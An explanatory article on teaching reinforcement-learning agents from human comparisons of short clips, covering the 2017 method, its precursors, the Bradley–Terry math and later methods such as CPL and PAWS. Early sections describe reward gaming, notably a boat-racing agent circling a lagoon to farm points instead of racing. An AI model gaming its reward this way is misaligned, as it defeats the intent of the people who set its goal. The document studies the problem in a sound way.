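# Teaching reinforcement-learning agents by having non-experts compare short clips of behaviour

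## Why teach a goal by comparison

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the numbers, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule down. Human comparisons can be used instead. A person, the teacher, watches two short video clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns from several hundred or more of these choices to predict what the teacher would prefer, and its output supplies the numbers. The best-known version comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested the method on Atari video games and simulated robots.

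### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

If a robot arm has to clean a table, the *agent* is the system that decides what the arm does. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image and the joint angles, and sends back an *action*, here a set of motor commands. The arm, the table and the crumbs make up the *environment*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it observes. In the systems discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network. Each attempt to clean the table produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. A *clip* is a second or two of a trajectory shown as video.

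In the textbook setting the environment also returns a *reward* at every step, a single number, and the *reward function* is the formula behind it. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total over a trajectory, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The reward is the only part of this calculation that describes the task. Suppose the arm earns a point for every crumb that leaves the camera's view. It can earn points by wiping the table, sweeping the crumbs onto the floor, or dropping the cloth over the lens.

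### Why rewards are hard to write

Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious reward function. The function has to work from the robot's sensors, and no sensor directly measures whether a table is clean. One could give a single point for a clean table at the end, but somebody would still have to write the test for a clean table, and an untrained arm would almost never earn the point, so it would have nothing to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that designers usually replace this sparse reward with a dense one that also gives points for partial progress. Each term in the dense reward is a guess about what progress looks like, and experts arrive at the reward by ad hoc trial and error, according to the same paper.

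OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case in which a game's score was a poor measure of the intended goal. Most people would say that the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough, and put the game into an internal benchmark. Their agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

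Writing the reward more carefully would help, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves a limit. A stand-in reward is safe, in the sense used here, if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the reward the designer intended. Across all policies, including those that act partly at random, a stand-in that ranks policies differently from the intended reward is safe only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward teaches nothing. The result is weaker when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, where useful safe pairs of stand-in and intended rewards always exist. A proof that a bad policy exists also does not mean that training will reach it, though it did in the lagoon.

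### What each way of teaching asks of the teacher

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) ranks the ways of conveying a goal by how much expertise each requires. Writing a reward requires the most, because the teacher must assign a number to any state the agent might reach. Demonstrating the task requires less, correcting an attempt by the agent less still, and saying which of two attempts is better requires the least.

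A teacher who demonstrates a task doesn't have to write a formula for the reward. The agent can copy what the teacher did, which is imitation learning, or a program can work out a reward function that would explain the teacher's behaviour and train the agent on it, which is inverse reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers proposed demonstrations as one remedy for the boat's behaviour, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course. But the teacher must be able to do the task with the agent's body. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention helicopter piloting, which only a trained pilot could demonstrate, and groups of robots with more moving parts than one person can control through a simple interface.

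A teacher who gives numerical scores can watch and rate the agent without having to perform the task. But a six in the first minute should mean the same as a six an hour later, when the agent has improved and the teacher may have come to expect more. Knox and Stone suspected that teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people prefer.

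To compare two clips, a person needs to do little more than recognise the better behaviour. Someone who could neither steer a robot arm nor define cleanliness can still see that a clip of the cloth moving over the crumbs is better than a clip of the arm jammed against the table's edge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

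Comparison has drawbacks. A plain choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so the method needs many of them. Akrour and colleagues point out that choosing is also hard early in training, when every attempt may look equally hopeless, and near the end, when the attempts are so close in quality that the teacher easily picks the wrong one. Comparing clips does not save human time by itself, either. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can judge all of it in any format. The reward model saves time by generalising from the small part that the teacher has judged, and a reward model could learn from scores too.

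### Work before 2017

Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, learns from live ratings. The trainer watches the agent act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program fits a model that predicts the trainer's approval of each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already taken long-term effects into account. Key presses arrive a moment late, so in the faster of their two tasks the program spread each rating over the agent's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

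Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program, and nobody told any of them how the algorithm worked. Knox and Stone told their Tetris trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of training. By the third game the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines a game, while the competing methods had learned little or nothing, although the best of those methods went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. On Mountain Car the trainers without a computer-science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better, but there were only four of them. Li, Hung and Whiteson later used feedback from 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of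 them children, to teach an agent to play the video game Infinite Mario. These studies gave some evidence that untrained people can teach an agent by rating its behaviour. However, the trainer must keep up with the agent in real time, and agents can learn the 2009 tasks quickly. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to tasks with far more complicated observations, but only in the same year as the comparison method.

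The early research on comparisons started from swarm robotics, where many small robots must achieve something together. The engineer knows what the swarm should do, but not what reward each robot should get, and can hardly demonstrate one robot's part. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) proposed that the robot demonstrate a policy and an expert rank it against earlier ones. A program uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, then picks a new one to show, favouring policies with a high estimate and policies unlike those the expert has already seen. The estimate is a weighted sum of features. The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, and each feature is the fraction of time that a trajectory spends in one cluster.

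They tested this in a simulator, with one robot crossing a maze and with two robots exploring an arena side by side. A formula ranked the trajectories in place of a person, for instance by preferring the one that came closer to the maze's exit. A program that does this is called a *simulated teacher*. The robot reached the exit after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings directly, without building an estimate from them.

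Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, changed how the program picks the next demonstration, so that it chooses the one whose ranking should most improve the final policy. They tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets a drug dose each month for a year. After about 15 comparisons it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which had begun with an expert's demonstration. Again, a formula made the comparisons; in the cancer task it chose the demonstration with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. The features came from the same automatic clustering as in 2011, so Christiano and colleagues were wrong about the 2012 method when they later wrote that this line of work relied on hand-coded features.

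*Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) reported a small experiment in which a person taught a wheeled robot to drive up to another robot with its lights on. The teacher touched the robot's front sensors for "better than the best so far" and its back sensors for "worse". The designers defined the robot's sixteen states and five manoeuvres by hand. All five runs produced a policy that reached the target after five comparisons. The teachers were the researchers themselves, yet one of them favoured the worse trajectory in one run, which threw the estimate off until the next comparison.

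*Programming by Feedback* (2014) allowed for teachers' mistakes. It assumed that a teacher always answers correctly when two attempts differ by more than some threshold, and that below the threshold the answers become more random as the difference shrinks. With simulated teachers, the method needed about 2 comparisons to balance a pole on a cart, 15 to keep a bicycle upright and 30 to cross a grid of 25 squares. In the grid runs, a simulated teacher of fixed competence made more mistakes when the program assumed a less competent one, because the program then learned more slowly and kept showing attempts that were hard to tell apart.

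All of these methods showed the teacher whole trajectories, which in the bicycle task could run to 30,000 steps. Akrour and colleagues noted in 2011 that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a trajectory. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used short clips instead, of 10 or 20 steps in three of its tasks and 300 steps, a few seconds of riding, in the bicycle task. Both clips in a pair began from the same state, so the method needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state. It assumed that the teacher has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would have done. The program keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after each answer.

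The choice of pairs mattered a great deal in some tasks. On Mountain Car, the agent learned no more from over 500 random pairs than from 50 well-chosen ones. But the teacher was a program, not a person. It had a hand-designed target policy and answered questions according to the same model that the learner assumed. The experiments show that the inference works if teachers behave as the model describes, but they did not test whether people do.

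Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but no longer required them to begin from the same state. They also replaced the weighted sum of features with neural networks, and related the networks' output to the teacher's choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. By their estimate, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, in less than ten times the human time, because each clip lasts only a second or two.

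### The three claims

In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) made the ambitious claim that the method allows "humans with no technical experience" to teach a reinforcement-learning system "a complex goal", in some cases with as little as 30 minutes of feedback. Evidence that non-experts can teach the system is not automatically evidence that the goal can be complex or that so little feedback is enough.

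One reason to teach a goal by comparison is that the method learns complex goals. Christiano and colleagues say the behaviours and environments they used were considerably more complex than any previously taught from human feedback. This is easy to believe, since the earlier work used mazes, pole-balancing and Tetris, but controlling a simulated robot is still far from getting a robot to clean a table.

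Another reason to teach by comparison is that it takes little human time. In the 2017 work, people spent between fifteen minutes and five hours per task and gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agent did. Leike and colleagues, however, thought the number of comparisons, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems.

The last claim is that the teacher needs no training in reinforcement learning or in engineering the task. The teacher must still know something about the task, since OpenAI concedes that the algorithm does only as well as the evaluator's sense of which behaviour looks correct. The earlier comparison studies offer the least evidence on this claim, because their teachers were formulas or the researchers who had designed the system.

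## How comparisons become a reward function

The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues turns a teacher's choices between clips into a numerical reward for every step the agent takes. It uses two neural networks, the policy and the reward model. The reward model, written $\hat r$, takes an observation and an action and returns a predicted reward, which replaces the true reward throughout training.

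### Three processes at once

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips out of the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person.
3. The program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

People compare clips while the agent trains against the current reward model and the reward model itself is still being updated. In the Atari experiments, the reward model processed about one answer for every ten steps of the agent's training. The policy determines which clips exist, the answers about those clips shape the reward model, and the reward model shapes the policy. An early mistake can therefore compound, and many of the algorithm's additional components exist to prevent that.

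The program stores each answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips and $\mu$ is a pair of weights that add up to 1. If the person prefers the first clip, $\mu = (1, 0)$, and if they prefer the second, $\mu = (0, 1)$. For a tie, $\mu = (0.5, 0.5)$. The program discards any pair that the person marks "can't tell".

The instructions for one task, in which a pole has to stay upright, show why ties and "can't tells" are different answers. They warned contractors to expect many ties, where the pole had already fallen, and many "can't tells", where it was off the side of the screen. Two fallen poles are equally bad, so the reward model should rate them alike. When the pole is out of view, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

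### From summed reward to a probability

To learn from these answers, the algorithm needs a choice model, a formula that links predicted rewards to the probability that a person prefers one clip. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted reward over each clip and compare the totals:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

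This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two totals, the formula simplifies to $1/(1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)})$, so the probability depends only on their difference. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 1.2 and the second a total of 0.5. The difference is 0.7, so the formula gives a probability of 0.668 that a person will prefer the first clip.

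The fit then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \Big( \mu_1 \log \hat P + \mu_2 \log (1 - \hat P) \Big)$$

Here $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of the pair, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two weights in $\mu$.

In the example, the loss is 0.40 if the person picks the first clip, 1.10 if they pick the second, and 0.75 for a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two totals are equal, so training on ties moves the totals closer together.

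The formula assumes that a teacher adds up the reward in each clip, called the partial return, and usually picks the clip with the larger total, making more mistakes when the totals are close. It ignores when in the clip something happens, and everything before and after the clip. The instructions likewise asked contractors to consider only what they saw in the clip, however the agent had got into that position. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) instead favours a choice model based on regret, which is how much worse a clip's actions are than the best ones available. But partial return remains common, and *UBP2* (2026) and *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) still use the 2017 formula.

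### How one answer moves the rewards

The formula scores whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at each step. To see how an answer about a clip reaches its steps, take a single comparison in which the person picked the first clip. Its loss is $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)})$. Differentiating with respect to the predicted reward at any one step $t$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r^1_t} = -(1 - \hat P), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r^2_t} = 1 - \hat P.$$

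Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the predicted reward for every step of the winning clip and lowers it for every step of the losing one. In the example, the gradient at each step has size $1 - 0.668 = 0.332$. This size is the same at every step because the right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$. If a robot stumbles through most of the winning clip and then lands a perfect jump in the last few frames, each stumbling step gets exactly as much credit as each step of the landing.

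Many comparisons together can still separate the steps that matter from those that don't. For example, one five-step clip from the video game Pong might contain four uneventful steps and one in which the agent hits the ball past its opponent, while the other clip contains five uneventful steps. All predicted rewards start at zero, so $\hat P$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, is 0.5. The person picks that clip, which pushes the reward for each of its steps up by 0.5 and the reward for each step in the other clip down by 0.5. The scoring step gets a push of +0.5. The uneventful step appears four times in the winning clip and five times in the losing one, so its pushes add up to −0.5. After this one comparison, the scoring step already has a higher predicted reward than the uneventful one.

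Suppose the agent's paddle also twitched in one of the four quiet steps. The twitch gets the same +0.5 as the point, and the answer gives no way to tell them apart. Telling them apart takes further comparisons in which the agent twitches and loses, or scores without twitching. In practice the pushes act on the weights of a neural network, so they also spread to frames that look similar. This helps the model generalise, but it can spread credit to the wrong things.

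Clips one step long would remove the ambiguity about which step made a clip better, but people need time just to understand what is happening in a very short clip. Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and settled on one to two seconds. That is 15 to 60 steps for the simulated robots and 25 for Atari.

### Teachers who slip

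People sometimes press the wrong key or look away, so they occasionally pick a far worse clip, however obvious the right answer is. The Bradley–Terry formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from $\hat P$ to $0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$. This makes little difference when the choice is close; for example, 0.668 becomes 0.651.

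The allowance for error matters a great deal when the right answer is obvious. Suppose a person picks a clip whose total predicted reward is 8 points lower than the other's. The plain formula gives that choice a probability of about 0.0003 and a loss of about 8.0. With the allowance, the probability is 0.0503 and the loss is 2.99, and no single answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss. The allowance also reduces the size of the gradient on the predicted reward of each step in the wrongly chosen clip, from almost 1, the largest possible, to 0.006.

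The plain model already predicts the correct answer to such an obvious question, so that answer barely changes it. One slip therefore outweighs about 3,000 correct answers to equally obvious questions, compared with 19 when the model allows for slips. If one answer in twenty is a slip, the plain model can't fit a gap of more than about 2.9 points between two clips, however different they are. This matters for the claim about non-experts because the 2017 contractors answered a question every three to five seconds, using the arrow keys.

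Allowing for occasional mistakes by the teacher means that a single correct answer will barely change a reward model that is confidently wrong, because the fit treats the answer as a mistake. The allowance also does not help when a teacher makes the same mistake every time, because the fit cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a preference.

### Fitting a network to a few hundred answers

The reward model for the simulated robots has two hidden layers of 64 units, with more than 4,000 weights between those layers alone. Human teachers judged 700 comparisons per robot task. A network of that size can memorise their answers and still predict badly for behaviour outside its training data.

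Christiano and colleagues train three predictors instead of one. Each is trained on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and the same size as the full set. In a sample drawn from 700 comparisons, some appear two or three times and about 37 percent ($1/e$) don't appear at all. Because the samples differ, the predictors disagree where the data are sparse.

Each predictor also has a validation set, a share of $1/e$ of the data that is not used to fit it. The training procedure penalises large weights and adjusts the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio is a sign of memorising and calls for a stronger penalty, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong. In some tasks, including the Atari games, the procedure also uses dropout, which switches off random units during training.

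Finally, the program rescales each predictor's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, then averages the three. Without the rescaling, the predictor with the largest numbers would dominate the average. Comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point, because adding 5 to the reward of every step adds the same amount to both clips' totals and changes no prediction. The spread matters because reinforcement-learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of their rewards. Christiano and colleagues set it to 1 for the robots and to 0.05 for Atari, where it let them keep the training settings they used with the real game scores.

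### Choosing the questions and timing them

To pick its questions, the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs from the agent's latest behaviour. Each of the three predictors estimates the probability that the person will prefer the first clip, and the program asks about the pairs where these estimates vary most. Suppose the predictors give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5 each for another. An answer about the first pair will contradict at least one predictor. The second pair may show two equally good clips, and asking about it would then waste a question.

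Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and in their tests it worsened results on some tasks. They would have preferred to ask the question whose answer was expected to be most useful, which is close to what Akrour's group tried in 2012.

Adikari and colleagues, whose method trains an agent for several teachers with conflicting preferences, ran a similar test with simulated teachers and a simulated running robot. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger worked only slightly better than choosing at random. Longer clips made a bigger difference, so they conclude that the amount of behaviour in each question matters more than which question is asked. But they held the number of questions fixed, so teachers shown longer clips also saw more behaviour in total. Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned more per clip from longer clips, but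 less per frame.

*PB²* (2025) gives one possible reason for small gains. In its experiments, the reward models in such a group quickly lost their diversity, and if three predictors always agree, there is no disagreement to guide the choice of clips.

The program requests comparisons most often at the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy moving at random. After that, the rate of requests falls as $2{,}000{,}000/(T + 2{,}000{,}000)$, where $T$ is the number of frames so far, reaching half its initial value after two million frames and a quarter after six million. In the Atari games, the reward model first trains on 500 comparisons of an untrained agent, because an agent that starts learning from an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy and never recover. When people made the comparisons, the schedule was only approximate because contractors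 worked at uneven speeds.

People have to keep comparing clips as training continues, because the agent's behaviour changes. A reward model trained only on random behaviour has no information about what separates a good performance from a very good one. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score. They also trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would carry enough weight. Each game had 5,500 answers, so the model eventually stopped training on the earliest ones.

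### Training the policy on a moving target

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm could in principle train the policy on the reward model's outputs, but these rewards keep changing, so the same behaviour may be rewarded differently later in training. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy towards actions that led to higher reward, because earlier work had used them successfully with changing rewards.

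"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trains its Atari agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which runs sixteen copies of the game in parallel and trains a second network to estimate how much reward is still to come. It trains its simulated robots with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The only change to the usual settings is an adjustment to TRPO's bonus for varied actions. TRPO normally relies on its update limit to keep the agent exploring, but the agent might settle on a behaviour too early when the reward is changing.

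The 2017 experiments did not use PPO, a successor to TRPO, although later papers sometimes associate the 2017 method with it. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives PPO as its example when it cites the 2017 paper on this step.

Policy-gradient methods of this kind discard experience after using it. The agent therefore has to gather more experience, but no outdated rewards remain in its training data. PEBBLE, a later method, keeps old experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes.

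### Endings that give the goal away

Many benchmark tasks end the episode when the agent fails, such as when the simulated Hopper, a one-legged robot, falls over. Ending the episode this way gives the agent information about the goal that no teacher provided.

Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and returns 1 for every step, and that an episode ends when the robot falls. With the discount factor used for the robots, 0.995, a Hopper that falls after 20 steps collects about 19 in total, and one that never falls collects nearly 200. The agent will therefore learn to stay upright, even though the reward model contains no information about doing so. If the model returned −1 for every step, the agent would do best to fall immediately and end the episode.

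Researchers in imitation learning ran into the same problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third and end the episode. Each step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version, and neither score reflects what it has learned.

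*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found reward bias in larger tasks. Agents given an always-positive reward formula failed to learn, and every episode ran to the time limit. An always-negative formula worked well in tasks where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, agents ended them sooner but succeeded less often.

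Christiano and colleagues removed episode endings triggered by the agent's behaviour, so that comparisons would be its only guidance. In the robot tasks, a fall no longer ends the episode but incurs a penalty in the true reward, and the agent has to learn from the comparisons that falling is bad. In the Atari games, the agent gets no signal when it loses a life or the game restarts, so it experiences one endless episode. (The paper's appendix is not quite consistent here, since its list of standard Atari settings still includes ending an episode when a life is lost.) The researchers also covered the on-screen score with a black box, because a network could have learned the reward directly from it.

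The standard robot tasks penalise strong motor forces. A person watching a video can't see those forces, so the penalty was dropped from the true reward.

These changes make the 2017 results more convincing, because a Hopper that stays upright in these experiments did not learn to do so from the simulator's rules.

### Fitting the policy straight to the comparisons

The reward model is useful but has drawbacks. Assmus and colleagues note that it needs extra memory and computation, that there is no true reward to check it against, and that it fits new kinds of behaviour poorly as the agent changes. Some newer methods leave out the reward model.

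*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the regret model of preferences. Consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. Two clips that both stop short of the goal have the same partial return, zero, even if one heads towards it and the other heads away. Their regrets differ because the one heading away contains worse decisions. Regret is based on the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$, which is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the expected future reward from following the best policy from $s$.

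In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent also earns a bonus, weighted by a number $\alpha$, for keeping its actions varied. In that setting the advantage and the best policy carry the same information:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Hejna and colleagues put the right-hand side into the choice model in place of the reward. With $\sigma^+$ for the winning clip and $\sigma^-$ for the losing one, it becomes

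$$P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t)}{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) + \exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)}.$$

When $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, a clip's score is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the clip's actions. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in another clip 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.2 and 0.05, so the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is $0.2/0.25 = 0.8$. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before, but it adjusts the policy directly, so there is no separate stage of reinforcement learning. The zero-point problem also disappears, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1.

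With unlimited answers from a teacher who follows the regret model, the method provably finds the best policy. But when answers are limited, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the losing clip's sum by a number between 0 and 1. Raising the probability of the actions in both clips then lowers the loss slightly, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

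The method was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program answering the comparisons according to the regret model. Using 10,000 comparisons, it beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the positions of the arm and objects directly. When the policy worked from camera images, it performed about as well as a method that first fits a reward model, but trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used about a fifth of the parameters. Because the program answered exactly as the method assumes, these results don't show that people answer that way.

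A smaller test used 100 or 500 human answers on four walking and hopping datasets. The method scored clearly highest on one, practically tied for first on another, and scored below the leading reward-model method on the other two, in one case by 48 points to 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who answered for that dataset followed fixed rules instead of judging by regret. Because there were so few answers, they first trained a model to predict the person's choices between whole clips, then used it to label many more pairs. This reintroduced a learned model of the person's judgments, although it did not assign rewards to single steps.

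A method without a reward model can need many judgments while the agent is still gathering experience. SP3O, for example, asks many judges to compare each pair of clips. It then inverts the Bradley–Terry formula to convert their votes into a difference in reward, so a 66.8 percent vote for one clip becomes a difference of 0.7. Finally, it makes the actions in the better clip more probable, in proportion to that difference.

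In the experiments, a program supplied 50 votes on each pair of clips. For a 1,000-step task with 50-step clips, the settings require 900 pairs per update over 100 updates, or 4.5 million votes. People working at the 2017 contractors' pace would need 3,750 to 6,250 hours to supply them. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only situations where feedback is easy to get. With a reward model, the 2017 robot tasks used 700 human answers each.

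### Keeping the model but using it only on whole clips

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) revisit the equal push on every step. The comparisons constrain only a clip's total reward, so many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the answers equally well. The usual algorithm still trains the agent on one of those divisions, as though the answers had determined each step's reward. PAWS keeps a learned model but never uses it to score individual steps.

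It first fits an advantage function $A_\phi$ to the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula with summed advantage in place of summed reward. It then trains the policy to imitate the actions in the recorded clips, and gives better clips more weight, by maximising

$$\sum_{\tau} w_\tau \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad w_\tau = e^{A_\phi(\tau)/\lambda},$$

where $A_\phi(\tau)$ is the total for the whole clip $\tau$. With $\lambda = 1$, a clip with a total of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as a clip with a total of 0. A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on fewer clips. The program sets $\lambda$ by working out how many clips effectively contribute, and aims for a fixed share of the data, 10 percent in the robot-arm tasks.

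PAWS succeeded 78 percent of the time on average across ten simulated robot-arm tasks when given 500 comparisons made by a program. The best competing method reached 73.5 percent, contrastive preference learning 67.6 percent, and plain imitation of the recorded behaviour, which uses no comparisons, 57.3 percent. With only 50 comparisons, the gaps were narrower. PAWS reached about 51 percent, plain imitation 46 percent and contrastive preference learning 43 percent.

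A more direct test of the argument applied the same advantage function to whole clips and to single steps. Whole clips gave 78 percent success with 500 comparisons, while single steps gave 63 to 67 percent, depending on the type of network. A good part of the gain therefore comes from avoiding per-step scores. The whole-clip policies still ranked clips only loosely as an expert policy would, with a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.05 for the single-step policies.

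Ten people who did not write the paper also gave 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. The two versions of PAWS opened a door 82 and 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best competing method. They led by only one or two points on pressing a button, well within the margin of error. Fifty comparisons are few enough for an ordinary person to give, but plain imitation already opened the door 74 percent of the time, so the agent learned mostly from the recorded behaviour.

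PAWS gives every action in a clip the same weight, which works when a clip is good or bad throughout. The test data came from four policies of different skill, so each clip showed one skill level from start to finish. Taranovic and colleagues expect the method to do worse on clips that mix good and bad actions, such as one in which a robot stumbles and then lands its jump.

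## The 2017 experiments in Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on fifteen benchmark tasks. They hid each task's true reward from the agent and used it to measure how much performance the agent lost by learning from comparisons instead. They then taught three goals that had no benchmark reward. These goals are closer to the method's intended use, but there was no score to check the results against, so the evidence for them is mainly videos.

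### The tasks and the teachers

Eight of the tasks use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant have to move to the right. Reacher is an arm that has to bring its tip to a target, and in the two pendulum tasks a cart has to keep one or two poles upright. The reward functions are simple formulas based on distances, positions and velocities, and Christiano and colleagues concede that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks. They used a neural network so that the same method would work for goals without a simple formula.

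The other seven tasks are the Atari games BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which the agent plays from the screen image. The researchers blanked out the score, and also the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

Contractors did most of the teaching. They received a short description of each task and compared pairs of clips, which lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. They averaged three to five seconds per answer and gave 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per game. Christiano and colleagues reported that this took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The upper figure looks a little low, since 5,500 answers take 4.6 hours at three seconds each and 7.6 hours at five.

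Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps. The clips in 5,500 comparisons contain 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of that total. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1 percent, which is too low for the Atari games.

Christiano and colleagues compared the human-taught agents with two others. One trained on the true reward in the ordinary way. The other learned from a simulated teacher, which always picked the clip that earned more true reward and called a tie when both earned the same. The simulated teacher gave 350, 700 or 1,400 answers on the robot tasks and 3,300 or 5,500 on Atari. (At one point the paper gives the robot figures for Atari too, apparently by mistake.)

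### Results on the robots

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks, though their progress was less steady and varied more between runs. Human answers were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones. Depending on the task, it took one to two human answers to match one simulated answer.

With 1,400 simulated answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, which surprised the researchers. The simulated teacher's answers come entirely from the true reward, so they can't contain extra information about the task. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better shaped, meaning that it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward. When a Hopper crouches and then leaps forward, for example, the true reward gives credit for the forward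 movement but not the crouch. Crouches tend to appear in the same clips as leaps, so the reward model may learn to give credit for both, and the agent then learns sooner that crouching is worthwhile. In the conference version, they add that the difference might also come from the scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions.

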